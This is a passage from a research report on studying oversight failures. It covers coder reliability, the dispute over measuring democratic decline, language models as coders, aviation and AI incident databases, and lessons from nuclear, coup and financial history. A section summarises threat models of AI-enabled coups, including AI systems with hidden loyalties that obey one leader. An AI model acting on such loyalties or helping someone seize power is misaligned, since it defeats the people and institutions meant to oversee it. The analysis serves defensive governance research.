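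| | Coder B: captured | Coder B: not captured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: captured | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Coder A: not captured | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Both coders would choose "captured" by chance in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and "not captured" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so *p*ₑ is 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means the coders achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance. This counts as "moderate" on a widely used scale, though the statisticians who proposed the scale in 1977 admitted that its divisions were arbitrary.

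The table also shows that the coding is less reliable for "not captured" than for "captured". At least one coder chose "captured" in 80 cases, and both did in 60 of these (75%). At least one chose "not captured" in 40 cases, and both did in only 20 (50%).

Kappa can be misleading when nearly all the cases belong in one category. If each coder labels 95 of 100 cases "captured" and they agree on 90, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is slightly below zero. The coders may be competent, but a collection of almost nothing but failures gives them few chances to show they can recognise anything else. Researchers should publish the full table alongside the kappa.

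High agreement doesn't prove that the codes are correct either. Cirone and Spirling describe the Mountains of Kong, a nonexistent range that European mapmakers drew across West Africa between 1798 and 1890. The range came from one explorer's account and later speculation, and mapmakers copied it from one another. Two coders working from these maps would have agreed perfectly that the mountains existed. The coup lists that draw on the same news reports have a similar weakness, so a better test would give coders different sources.

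### Expert judgement and the dispute over democratic decline

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based in Sweden, uses a statistical model to handle disagreement between coders. It usually asks at least five experts to rate each country on each question that calls for judgement. One question asks how often the government complies with important high court decisions it disagrees with, on a five-point scale from "never" to "always". The ratings are close to a yearly measure of override.

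Experts may see the same situation but apply different standards. In simplified form, the model gives the probability that expert *r* chooses category *k* or lower as

*P*(score ≤ *k*) = Φ(*τ*ᵣₖ − *β*ᵣ*z*)

where *z* is the country's true level, *β*ᵣ reflects how reliably the expert perceives it, and *τ*ᵣₖ is the point at which the expert moves from category *k* to the next one up. Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

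For example, suppose *z* is 0 and two equally reliable experts (*β* = 1) are deciding whether a government "usually" complies with its courts. A lenient expert with a threshold of −0.5 has a 69% chance of choosing "usually" or "always", compared with 31% for a strict expert with a threshold of 0.5. The model estimates these thresholds partly from experts who rate several countries and from ratings of short descriptions of invented countries. It then combines the ratings into an estimate with a margin of uncertainty, giving more weight to reliable experts.

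However, the model assumes that each expert's thresholds stay the same over time. If every expert became stricter by 0.5 in the same few years, a country that had stayed at 0.5 would appear to have fallen to 0. Adding more experts wouldn't correct this error if the same alarming news had made them all stricter.

*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) raised the possibility that something like this had happened. V-Dem's figures show a steep decline in democracy. Science News' *Is U.S. democracy in decline?* reports that the project counted 42 countries becoming more autocratic in 2023, compared with 11 in 2003, and that the share of the world's population living in autocracies rose from 50% to more than 70% over the same period. Little and Meng instead examined indicators that need less judgement, such as how incumbents perform in elections, along with measures of limits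 on executives and of media freedom. They found little evidence of a global decline over the past decade.

The two sides' figures don't measure the same thing. Population shares depend heavily on a few large countries. V-Dem moved India, which has almost a fifth of the world's people, from its democracies to its autocracies, so a disputed judgement about one country accounts for much of the rise in the share of people living in autocracies. A count of declining countries also doesn't show how far each has declined, or how many others have improved.

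In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied on behalf of V-Dem, criticising gaps in Little and Meng's data and arguing that the index built from that data was a poor guide to individual countries. Simple indicators might also miss a real decline, because a leader can hold elections on time and leave the courts' powers untouched while putting private pressure on judges and editors. Little and Meng accept in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that the world could be becoming less democratic only in ways that take judgement to detect, but they say existing evidence doesn't justify that claim.

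In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried to combine the approaches. They used observable facts to predict the scores in three democracy indices, then examined the trend those facts alone implied. The decline began later and was milder than some of the original indices suggested, and the average level of democracy had either stayed the same or fallen modestly. Two of the four researchers, John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein, had also helped write V-Dem's reply, so the result does not simply vindicate V-Dem's critics. The two critics, Little and Meng, write in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that everyone in the debate agrees that democracy is declining in at least some countries.

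This choice would be harder for researchers who code oversight. They can count fines, dismissals and vetoes without much judgement, but a captured regulator may keep issuing small fines, and a board that has lost real authority may never try to dismiss anyone. Expert ratings could reflect these failures, although a well-publicised scandal might make experts judge every regulator more harshly. Recording the counts and ratings separately would at least show when they diverge.

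### Language models as coders

Language models can apply a codebook to far more documents than a team of people can read. In *Evaluating bias within an epistemological framework for AI-based research in the humanities*, Oberbichler and Petz (2025) distinguish biases in the models from those that arise when researchers apply them, and recent tests have found both.

Language models do well at placing political texts on a scale. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Gaël Le Mens and Aina Gallego (2025) asked models where tweets, party manifestos and speeches stood on policy questions. The best models' answers correlated above 0.90 with benchmarks from human coders or legislators' votes. But scores can correlate highly without matching. A coder who scored every text exactly one point too high would correlate perfectly with the correct scores and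 get every one wrong.

Following a detailed codebook proved harder. In *Codebook LLMs* (2025), Andrew Halterman and Katherine Keith tested fairly small open models on codebooks for protests, political violence and party manifestos. The models often failed to follow the written definitions, but further training on human-labelled examples improved their performance substantially. A model may rely on the everyday meaning of a word like "capture" even when the codebook defines it more narrowly.

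Errors that look small can change a study's conclusions. Joachim Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025). Even the best models' labels led to a different conclusion than human labels did for about one in three hypotheses. Researchers could also get the result they wanted by trying several models and prompts, much as Lustick's coders could by choosing among historians.

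Stronger models have since replaced the ones in these studies, so agreement with human coders is probably higher now. But stronger models are also more likely to know how a case ended, which may bias their coding. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa (2024) found that models used such knowledge when predicting election winners from candidates' biographies and business risks from company earnings calls. They also found problems with simply telling a model to ignore later events.

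A model coding oversight failures might recognise Enron and enter "information gap: yes" because its training data covered the bankruptcy, even if the board papers don't support that code. Researchers could remove the names and dates, then ask the model to identify the company. If it can, its codes for the conditions before the failure are no more blind to the outcome than those of a person who remembers the scandal. Obscure cases and newly opened archives would test the model's coding better, especially if human coders had labelled the same documents without knowing the outcome.

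## What accident and AI incident databases have achieved

Histories of a disaster usually come from people who already knew how it ended. Systems for reporting accidents and near misses can avoid this hindsight because they collect accounts within days, often of events that harmed nobody. Some have also run long enough to show whether collecting reports of failures changes what people do.

### Aviation's confidential reports

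On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, killing everyone on board. Its crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

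The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 to fill this gap. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, because the FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules. The FAA recognised that this role would discourage people from trusting the program, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else can send NASA a written account of something that went wrong. An analyst removes the details that could identify the reporter and looks for hazards. If a hazard needs fixing, NASA sends an alert to an organisation with the authority to act. It also publishes selected reports in a searchable database.

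In return, reporters get limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no penalty if the pilot acted inadvertently and committed no crime, as JDA Solutions' *These are the times for all good pilots* explains. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists two more conditions: the pilot must report within 10 days, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

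By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, more than two-thirds of them from pilots. It issued 36 alerts that month, 13 of them about airport facilities or procedures.

NASA credits the reports with contributing to several changes, including training that teaches crews to work together, a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, and equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. But this list comes from a newsletter celebrating the program's anniversary, and NASA itself calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". A researcher could use process tracing to check each claim, starting from the original reports. The general fall in air accidents can't show how much the reports helped, because flying became safer for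 many reasons at once. After the 1974 crash, for instance, the FAA also required airliners to carry an alarm that sounds when they fly too close to the ground.

ASRS is therefore good evidence that people will report their own mistakes under the right conditions, but weaker evidence that their reports save lives. Alerts and reports also can't force an overseer to act. In November 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, a captain complained to ASRS that the aircraft's manual was badly inadequate, but the FAA didn't ground the plane until after the second crash.

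### Japan's Failure Knowledge Database

The closest precedent for a general database of failures is Japan's Failure Knowledge Database, which the Japan Science and Technology Agency opened to the public in 2005. It held more than 1,100 cases from mechanical engineering, materials, chemicals and construction. Yotaro Hatamura, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, directed the project. He argued that people in one industry rarely learn from accidents in another, and that information about failures fades with time, gets reduced to a simple story, and stays hidden where the failure happened.

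Hatamura and colleagues had set out its structure in a 2003 paper. They described every failure as a chain of cause, action and result, and chose the terms for each link from a branching diagram that they called a mandala. The main causes ranged from ignorance and carelessness to poor organisation. Each record also included a prose account of the failure and a general lesson, so that a bridge engineer could learn from an accident at a chemical plant.

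The 1999 nuclear accident at Tokaimura shows what such a chain records. Workers preparing uranium fuel poured too much solution into a tank, which set off a nuclear chain reaction and killed two of them. The cause was ignorance of the danger combined with the company's disregard for approved procedures, the action was pouring the solution, and the result was the chain reaction. But the company had departed from the approved procedure for years, and government inspectors had not stopped it. A scheme built around actions has no obvious place for a regulator's inaction, although a coder could list it among the causes.

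The agency closed the service in March 2011, the month of the Fukushima disaster, and Hatamura's institute took over the material. Two months later the government chose him to lead its inquiry into the disaster, which was separate from the parliamentary commission's. Teachers and engineers have used the cases for training, but that doesn't show that any company changed a design because of them. The closure is a warning to anyone planning a similar database, because its value depends on long-term funding for maintenance.

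### The AI collections in 2026

Sean McGregor began the AI Incident Database in 2018 with aviation as his model. Its editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). By May 2026 they had collected 6,173 reports (McGregor's talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, 2026), many of which describe the same incidents.

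The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, automatically gathers a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm.

The MIT AI Risk Repository lists risks described in other documents, whether or not they have happened. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), it contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, and most of these risks fit into 24 categories. A related project, the AI Incident Tracker, uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's records into these categories.

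| Collection | What an entry describes | Size in 2026 | How entries get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A harm or near harm | Numbering up to 1618 at the end of July | Anyone can submit one, and editors review it |
| OECD monitor | An incident or hazard in the news | About 19,565 in early December | Software selects and labels news stories |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | A risk in a published framework | 1,725 | Researchers extract it from documents |

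None of these totals measures how often AI causes harm. Atherton says the 109 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between February and April 2026 include older ones that editors had missed, some found by searching Balkan news. The OECD total rose by about 2,500 between mid-September and early December, but recent entries classed as "hazards" include Elon Musk warning that AI could wipe out humanity and the Greek prime minister telling students about fake videos.

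The AI Incident Database also hosts taxonomies that describe incidents in more detail. One, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers what a system was for, how it worked and what technical fault caused the harm. Its coders mark each answer as "known" or "potential", because news reports seldom reveal how a system works. Coders had classified 188 of the database's more than 750 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote. A database of oversight failures could use the same labels to distinguish documented motives from suspected ones.

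### Evidence that anyone changed a decision

In *Funding the AIID* (2026), McGregor reports that the AI Incident Database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025 and that central banks and companies are among the organisations that rely on it. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), figures from MIT's tracker have appeared in *Time* magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report.

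The best evidence of influence concerns the rules for reporting incidents. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, says that the database helped lay the groundwork for the OECD's common reporting framework, which led standards bodies to start work of their own. If so, the database changed what other organisations collect, but that does not by itself make an AI system safer.

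A more direct use comes from Trustible, a company that sells AI governance software and sponsors the database. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes the company's method. A language model writes a short statement of what the system in each incident was meant to do, and another for each use of AI that a client has listed. Software then finds pairs with similar meanings. A company that plans to use one programming assistant can therefore learn of an incident in which a different one produced unlicensed code. The paper gives no example of a client that changed or dropped a plan as a result.

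McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would collect incidents and share them with one another. He writes that after eight years this "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

### Why overseers are missing from the records

Incident records concentrate on a system and the people it harmed. The largest study of these records so far, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), examined what happened afterwards. It used 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and a third public collection, AIAAIC, with one news article for each. A language model extracted the responses that each article described and sorted 6,893 of the entries into 32 categories of response, such as investigations, court action and denial.

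Legal or regulatory action appeared in 34% to 45% of the classified entries, depending on the collection. Some of these entries could serve as negative cases in a database of oversight. In 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it after correcting several of the violations.

Cases in which an overseer failed are much harder to find. The model labeled 2,803 entries, or 29%, as having no response. Some of these may be incidents that a regulator should have dealt with and didn't, but the label also covers articles that didn't mention a response and articles that weren't about an AI incident. Popchanovska and colleagues also used the first article linked to each incident, which will usually predate any inquiry into what a regulator knew. They found denial or avoidance in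 only 3% to 4% of classified entries and think the true share is higher, because a company's silence rarely makes the news.

The two human coders agreed least on "conflict of interest protections", the category closest to regulatory capture, with a kappa of 0.17 compared with 0.76 overall. They worked from category names without definitions, so clearer instructions might help.

MIT's taxonomy offers a more direct test because it includes the category "governance failure", which the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines as regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI development. The category is one of six in a group covering social, economic and environmental harm. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows no more than three incidents a year in that whole group between 2015 and 2025, so it contains at most 33 governance failures from those 11 years, and probably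 far fewer.

This is better explained by how the tracker sorts incidents than by oversight of AI rarely failing. The language model must choose a single category for each incident. If a driverless car hits someone after a regulator ignored earlier warnings, the crash will probably go under "lack of capability or robustness", without recording the regulator's part. The definition of governance failure is also too narrow for this purpose, since a regulator can have up-to-date rules and still give way to a company. The tracker's own accuracy test used ten incidents, only one of which came from the group that includes governance failure.

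The tracker also labels only 2% of incidents "pre-deployment", although a board or regulator often makes its crucial mistake before deployment, when it approves a product. Yet the 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers and to governance bodies, including regulators.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how much an incident record can leave out. Tax officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues say the incident is hard to date because it is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended. Someone studying oversight would ask who failed to stop the harm, and why. In 2017 a legal adviser inside the tax authority warned that it had treated families wrongly, but her superiors didn't act on her advice.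 A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 also criticised parliament for the harsh law and the administrative courts for upholding harsh decisions for years. This one incident could supply at least three records of oversight failure, one each for the adviser's superiors, parliament and the courts.

### Why people hide oversight failures

Under-reporting affects every AI incident database. McGregor blames liability for much of it, because a company that documents harm from its products may have to hand those documents to people suing it. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This might make products safer, but it would give outsiders little information about the incidents.

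He advises governments to begin with security incidents, since companies are used to sharing those. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require companies to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious or safety-critical ones. Regulators would learn about companies' failures from such reports, but the public would not find out how the regulators themselves had failed.

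Confidential reporting on the aviation model would probably work less well for oversight failures. A pilot who has made a mistake gains from reporting it if

*q·L* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the FAA will find out anyway, *L* is the cost of the penalty that a report would remove, and *c* is the cost of reporting. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance of a suspension that would cost the pilot $10,000. Filing a report is then worth $2,000, far more than the hour it takes.

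By contrast, few people know when an official has quietly dropped a rule to please a company, so *q* is small. Immunity from punishment would not protect the official from public disgrace, so much of the loss would remain even after a report. *c* is large because the report itself might expose the secret. ASRS also gives no immunity for deliberate acts. Capture, as Carpenter and Moss define it, requires deliberate action by the industry, and the officials who go along with it may do so knowingly.

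Anonymity is harder to protect as well. NASA can hide one pilot among thousands, but there are only a handful of leading AI labs, and people in the industry would recognize an account of a boardroom dispute at one of them even with the names removed. To collect reports about regulators, the host would need to be independent of the government too.

Capture and override, the two main forms of failure, create different incentives to stay silent. In capture, the company and the regulator both benefit from secrecy, so the facts usually emerge through a whistleblower or an inquiry. In an override, the defeated overseer may want people to know. Helen Toner, for example, spoke publicly about OpenAI after losing her board seat. A database that relied on voluntary reports would therefore probably contain too many overrides and too few cases of capture, and its users could misjudge how common each one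 is.

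## Studies that apply past oversight failures to AI

AI incident records rarely mention the overseer, so researchers studying AI oversight usually draw lessons from older industries. Those lessons may not apply to AI, even if they are accurate about the past.

### Eleven compliance failures

*Navigating AI Compliance* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2024), written for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, collects eleven failures and sorts them into three categories. The failures include the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, the 737 MAX and FTX. Tkeshelashvili and Saade also held more than 20 interviews with AI labs, lawyers, compliance officers and others, and two closed-door discussions.

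| Category | What went wrong | Examples they give |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Executives did not commit to compliance or build the policies and structures for it | Lehman Brothers, FTX, the blood-testing company Theranos |
| Procedural | Procedures and training did not match the organisation's own policies | Chernobyl, Three Mile Island |
| Performance | An employee did not follow a process, or an automated system malfunctioned | Three Mile Island, the 2024 CrowdStrike computer outage |

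Tkeshelashvili and Saade state that the categories overlap, and they put Three Mile Island in two of them. Overlap is manageable if coders have rules for when to apply each category, but the report gives no such rules and no measure of coder agreement. It also defines an institutional failure as leading to "foreseeable failures". A coder who knows that Lehman went bankrupt will find it easy to call the bankruptcy foreseeable, which is the hindsight bias that Fischhoff demonstrated.

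Tkeshelashvili and Saade chose what they call "some of the most consequential" failures in industries close to AI, without saying what larger set they chose from. All eleven cases ended badly. The closest they come to a case where failure was avoided is a remark about the CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty security update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers but no Macs. They say that Apple's more closed system doesn't give outside software such deep access. But the faulty update was for Windows, so the outage didn't test whether a closed system would have protected the Macs.

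This weakens their lessons about causes. OceanGate, for example, never put its Titan submersible through the standard outside safety review, and the vessel imploded with five people aboard. Tkeshelashvili and Saade conclude from this case that AI labs should invite outside evaluators. The advice is sensible, but a single accident can't show how much outside review reduces the risk.

The sources vary in quality. The entries on Challenger, Chernobyl and the 737 MAX cite official inquiries, while others rely on news reports, company statements and, in one case, a general business website. Tkeshelashvili and Saade sensibly mark three recent cases as only "possibly" fitting their categories. They date the loss of the Titan to 2022, but it happened in June 2023, the same month as the news stories they cite.

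The report's main limitation for studying oversight is that its categories describe companies. It lists "regulatory oversight lapses" among the key failures in only three of the eleven cases: Lehman, the 737 MAX and, possibly, a data breach at the genetic-testing firm 23andMe. The categories don't distinguish a regulator that lacked information from one that knew of a danger and gave in. The report is more useful as a checklist for compliance officers than as the "predictive model" mentioned in its introduction.

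### What nuclear history can offer

The works that Hatz reviewed draw in more depth on a single history, that of nuclear policy. Many don't try to copy nuclear policy, and some use it as a warning. For instance, the philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He concluded that an AI project with equally tight security would still leak its main ideas, so it couldn't count on a long lead to give it time for safety work.

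Other researchers use history to widen the range of options that people take seriously. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Governments discussed the plan seriously before it failed, and some researchers cite it to argue that equally ambitious plans for AI are not absurd.

Critics reply that the two technologies differ too much. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which has one use, AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead its development, software is hard to detect, and experts disagree about the danger. Hatz answers that nuclear history can provide warnings and new options without being a close match, and that finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson.

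The critics are right to object to copying nuclear policies directly. Inspectors can weigh uranium but not software, so a treaty that depends on weighing something would need a substitute to work for AI, and several proposals focus on computer chips for this reason. The objection is much weaker against a warning like Ord's, which depends on how spies and scientists behave. But Hatz's last argument is weaker than it seems, because a researcher who rejects a nuclear policy for AI relies mainly on knowledge of AI.

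A harder problem is that people can draw different lessons from the same failure. Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan to its terms, which seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe stress Cold War tensions, fears about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. A fairer treaty might have succeeded if the terms were to blame, but might have changed nothing if the cause was the Cold War. Someone drafting an AI treaty needs to know which explanation is right and can't learn that from the analogy.

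Hatz's method also favours the analogy. The review included only works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, so it would probably have left out an article that found nothing useful there. The 43 works therefore show how researchers use the comparison, but not how often it succeeds. The Baruch Plan also isn't an oversight failure as this report defines it, because the body it proposed was never created.

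### When a question lies outside the data

People who argue about whether two domains are "too different" rarely specify how much difference is too much. King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, offer a way to test whether answering a question from statistical data requires interpolating between known cases or extrapolating beyond them.

Suppose a researcher knows how much foreign aid countries receive after one natural disaster in a year and after three. The amount after two disasters is probably near those figures. The amount after four is much less certain, because different curves can fit the known cases equally well and diverge beyond them. A better statistical fit doesn't solve this, since the data don't show which curve is right.

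With several variables, the boundary between interpolation and extrapolation is the convex hull. King and Zeng compare it to a rubber band stretched around nails on a board, where each nail is a past case. A new case *x* lies inside the hull if it is a weighted average of past cases,

*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The test doesn't use the outcome, so a researcher can run it before deciding what to predict.

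King and Zeng applied the convex hull test to the State Failure Task Force's data. They asked what would happen if each autocracy became a full democracy, and each full democracy an autocracy, with everything else unchanged. Only 28% of the 5,814 cases fell inside the hull. Poland becoming an autocracy in 1990 was inside, because there were autocracies that otherwise resembled Poland, but Canada becoming one in 1996 was outside.

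Two variables are enough to show how this works for oversight: how many people must cooperate to defeat an overseer and how long the overseer has to respond. The past episodes in this table are invented.

| Past episode | People who must cooperate | Days to respond |
|---|---|---|
| A company hides a defect from its regulator | 10 | 300 |
| Plotters attempt a coup | 2,000 | 1 |
| An army defies its government for months | 2,000 | 300 |

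The hull is the triangle between these three points. A revolt by 1,000 employees that gives a board 200 days to respond lies inside it, because it is a weighted average of the three episodes, with weights of about a half, a third and a sixth. If AI let 50 people defeat an overseer within five days, each number would be within the range of past experience, but the combination would lie outside the triangle, because no past episode was both small and fast. If one person could do it in an hour, both numbers would also be outside the range.

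King and Zeng also measure how far a case lies from the data. They divide the difference between two cases on each variable by that variable's range, then average the results. The case with 50 people and five days is about 0.5 from its nearest neighbour. In the democracy data, they count cases within about 0.1 as near.

The result depends on which scales the researcher uses for the variables. A case with 50 people and 100 days lies outside the triangle drawn on ordinary scales, but inside one drawn on logarithmic scales, where the distance from 10 people to 100 is the same as from 100 to 1,000. A researcher should therefore choose the scales before running the test.

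Sambanis and Michaelides (2008), in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference*, objected that the test warns of extrapolation too often. In their simulations, it often did so where they had created no risk of bias from extrapolation. The warnings became more common as they added variables or removed cases.

King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, replied that a good test should do this. Sambanis and Michaelides knew the population behind their simulated data, but researchers almost never know the population behind real data. When King and Zeng reran the simulation, they found that the distance from each case to its closest match also grew as variables increased and cases decreased. With ten variables, each divided into ten groups, putting one case in every combination would take ten billion cases. King and Zeng concede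 that their test may be too cautious for someone who already knows the right model.

Both sides' arguments apply to a database of oversight failures. When every field is a yes-or-no answer, any combination of answers that has never occurred lies outside the hull. As with the empty rows in QCA, such combinations soon outnumber the past cases as fields are added, and many differ from a past case in only one answer. The distance measure helps because it separates these from combinations with no close precedent. A conclusion about a case outside the hull rests on assumptions as well as on past cases, though it may still be right.

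In *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference*, King and Zeng list five options for a researcher who gets a warning of model dependence: report the added uncertainty, collect cases closer to the question, find a theory strong enough to choose between models, test the theory's other predictions where data exist, or ask a different question. Someone worried about AI and coups could take the last option and ask how past coups that needed unusually few people turned out.

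### If AI replaces the people a coup needs

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could reduce the first of those two variables to nearly zero. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help. If AI systems could do all of that work and obeyed one leader, the leader would no longer need those people's cooperation. Davidson and his co-authors also worry that someone could build systems with hidden loyalties, or keep the most capable systems from everyone else.

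Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar assume that AI surpasses the best human experts in several relevant fields and that institutions rely on it. They expect armies to test such systems carefully and the public to demand that the systems obey the law, but fear that competition between countries could cut this process short. They reason mostly from incentives, since no AI-enabled coup has happened.

If they are right, some of what researchers know about coups will stop applying. About half the attempts on Powell and Thyne's list succeeded, but all of them relied on human supporters, so that rate can't predict how often coups without human supporters would succeed. The refusals by French conscripts in 1961 would have no equivalent. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much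 of society had turned against it. Powerful enough AI might let such a government keep governing without society's help.

Davidson finds Singh's theory fairly convincing and concludes from it that a minority can win if everyone else does nothing. This lesson would still apply to machines. A military AI system that shut down during a constitutional crisis would do nothing to stop whoever still had working forces, even though shutting down may look safe. During the 1981 coup attempt in Spain, generals ordered some units to stay in their barracks and recalled others. The designer of an AI system would have to decide in advance who could give it such orders.

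In Japan in 1931, the cabinet was responsible for policy but could not command the army, and officers exploited this unclear authority. Davidson and his co-authors describe a similar problem in a hypothetical military system whose makers train it to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. Such gaps in authority are easier to close before a crisis, and they can be closed regardless of how many people a coup needs.

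Their proposed safeguards include requiring several high-ranking officials to approve major orders, buying military AI from several suppliers, and letting independent auditors look for hidden loyalties. Using several suppliers resembles counterbalancing, which De Bruin found works mainly because members of rival forces have their own reasons to resist. AI systems from different suppliers would have no such reasons unless their makers built them to refuse unlawful orders, so using several suppliers might add little protection on its own.

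Coup history will probably stay useful as long as people command, supply and repair the machines. How long that lasts depends on technology and can't be predicted from a list of past coups.

### Industry influence and the lessons of finance

Companies could also weaken oversight of AI while the rules are being written. For a 2024 paper, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 described advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 influence over academic research. The experts mostly worried that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. This is close to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

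Interviews record what well-placed people believe. They can reveal private influence that the news reports used by Birhane and colleagues would miss, but they can't show that a particular rule would have been stronger without that influence. Neither study meets all three of Carpenter and Moss's requirements for proving capture.

A newer proposal would have AI labs write binding safety rules under government supervision (Thomas, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, 2026). It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Google adopted this structure in a framework it published in June, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). The testing organisation that Demis Hassabis proposed in July is also modelled on FINRA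 (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). By September the Trump administration was reportedly considering such a body (Washington Examiner, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, 2026).

Google's support alone is weak evidence of capture, because a company may also want a regulator when it fears that a reckless rival will harm the whole industry. Stigler would have looked for rules that kept out smaller competitors.

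A summary of the plan, *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, accepts that industry might capture the new body but argues that any regulator would face the same risk. Companies already lobby in private, and a formal process would give the government and outsiders a defined role. It adds that industry funding would let the body pay market wages, which could reduce its dependence on the labs for expertise.

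FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, is a good test of that defence. It regulated the dealers who set prices on the Nasdaq stock market. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The SEC concluded in 1996 that dealers had too much influence over the association and that it had failed to enforce its rules properly. The association then had to give people from outside the industry a larger role in running it.

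The episode supports both sides. The dealers' association failed to protect investors from its members, but the SEC had the authority to investigate the association and demand changes. An AI oversight body without a strong public supervisor would lack that second check. Christie and Schultz also found the pattern in trading data that outsiders could obtain, but AI labs publish much less about their internal models.

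The opposite worry is that the government will gradually take control of self-regulation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how the SEC gained increasing control over the rules of private financial regulators, though Cato considers some of this justified. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, identifies antitrust law as the main limit on self-regulation for AI, because companies that agree on rules may also be agreeing not to compete. The Nasdaq dealers are an example of this risk.

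Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, takes a different lesson from finance. Before the crisis of 2008, regulators could discover a risk without anyone acting on it, and reviews of single banks missed risks that were building up across all of them. Mehta sees the same gaps in AI oversight, where one technique for defeating a model's safeguards might work at several labs. One of the proposed measures, Effective Compute-at-Risk, is

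*ECAR* = *C* × *A* × *R*

where *C* is the computing power used to train a model, *A* is how independently it can act, and *R* is how much of the outside world it can reach. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1. If *C* is 100 and *A* is 0.8, a model with a reach of 0.01 scores 0.8. If someone connects it to more systems and *R* rises to 0.5, the score becomes 40, and Mehta would require stronger safeguards. Because an isolated model would score almost nothing however capable it was, Mehta sets a minimum for *R* above a certain level of capability.

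Nobody has yet calibrated this measure on real models. Mehta also cautions that a good banking rule may not last long enough to matter in the next crisis. In 2023, the United States tightened its process for designating financial firms whose failure would endanger others, and a 2026 proposal would partly reverse the change.

### AI oversight in 2026

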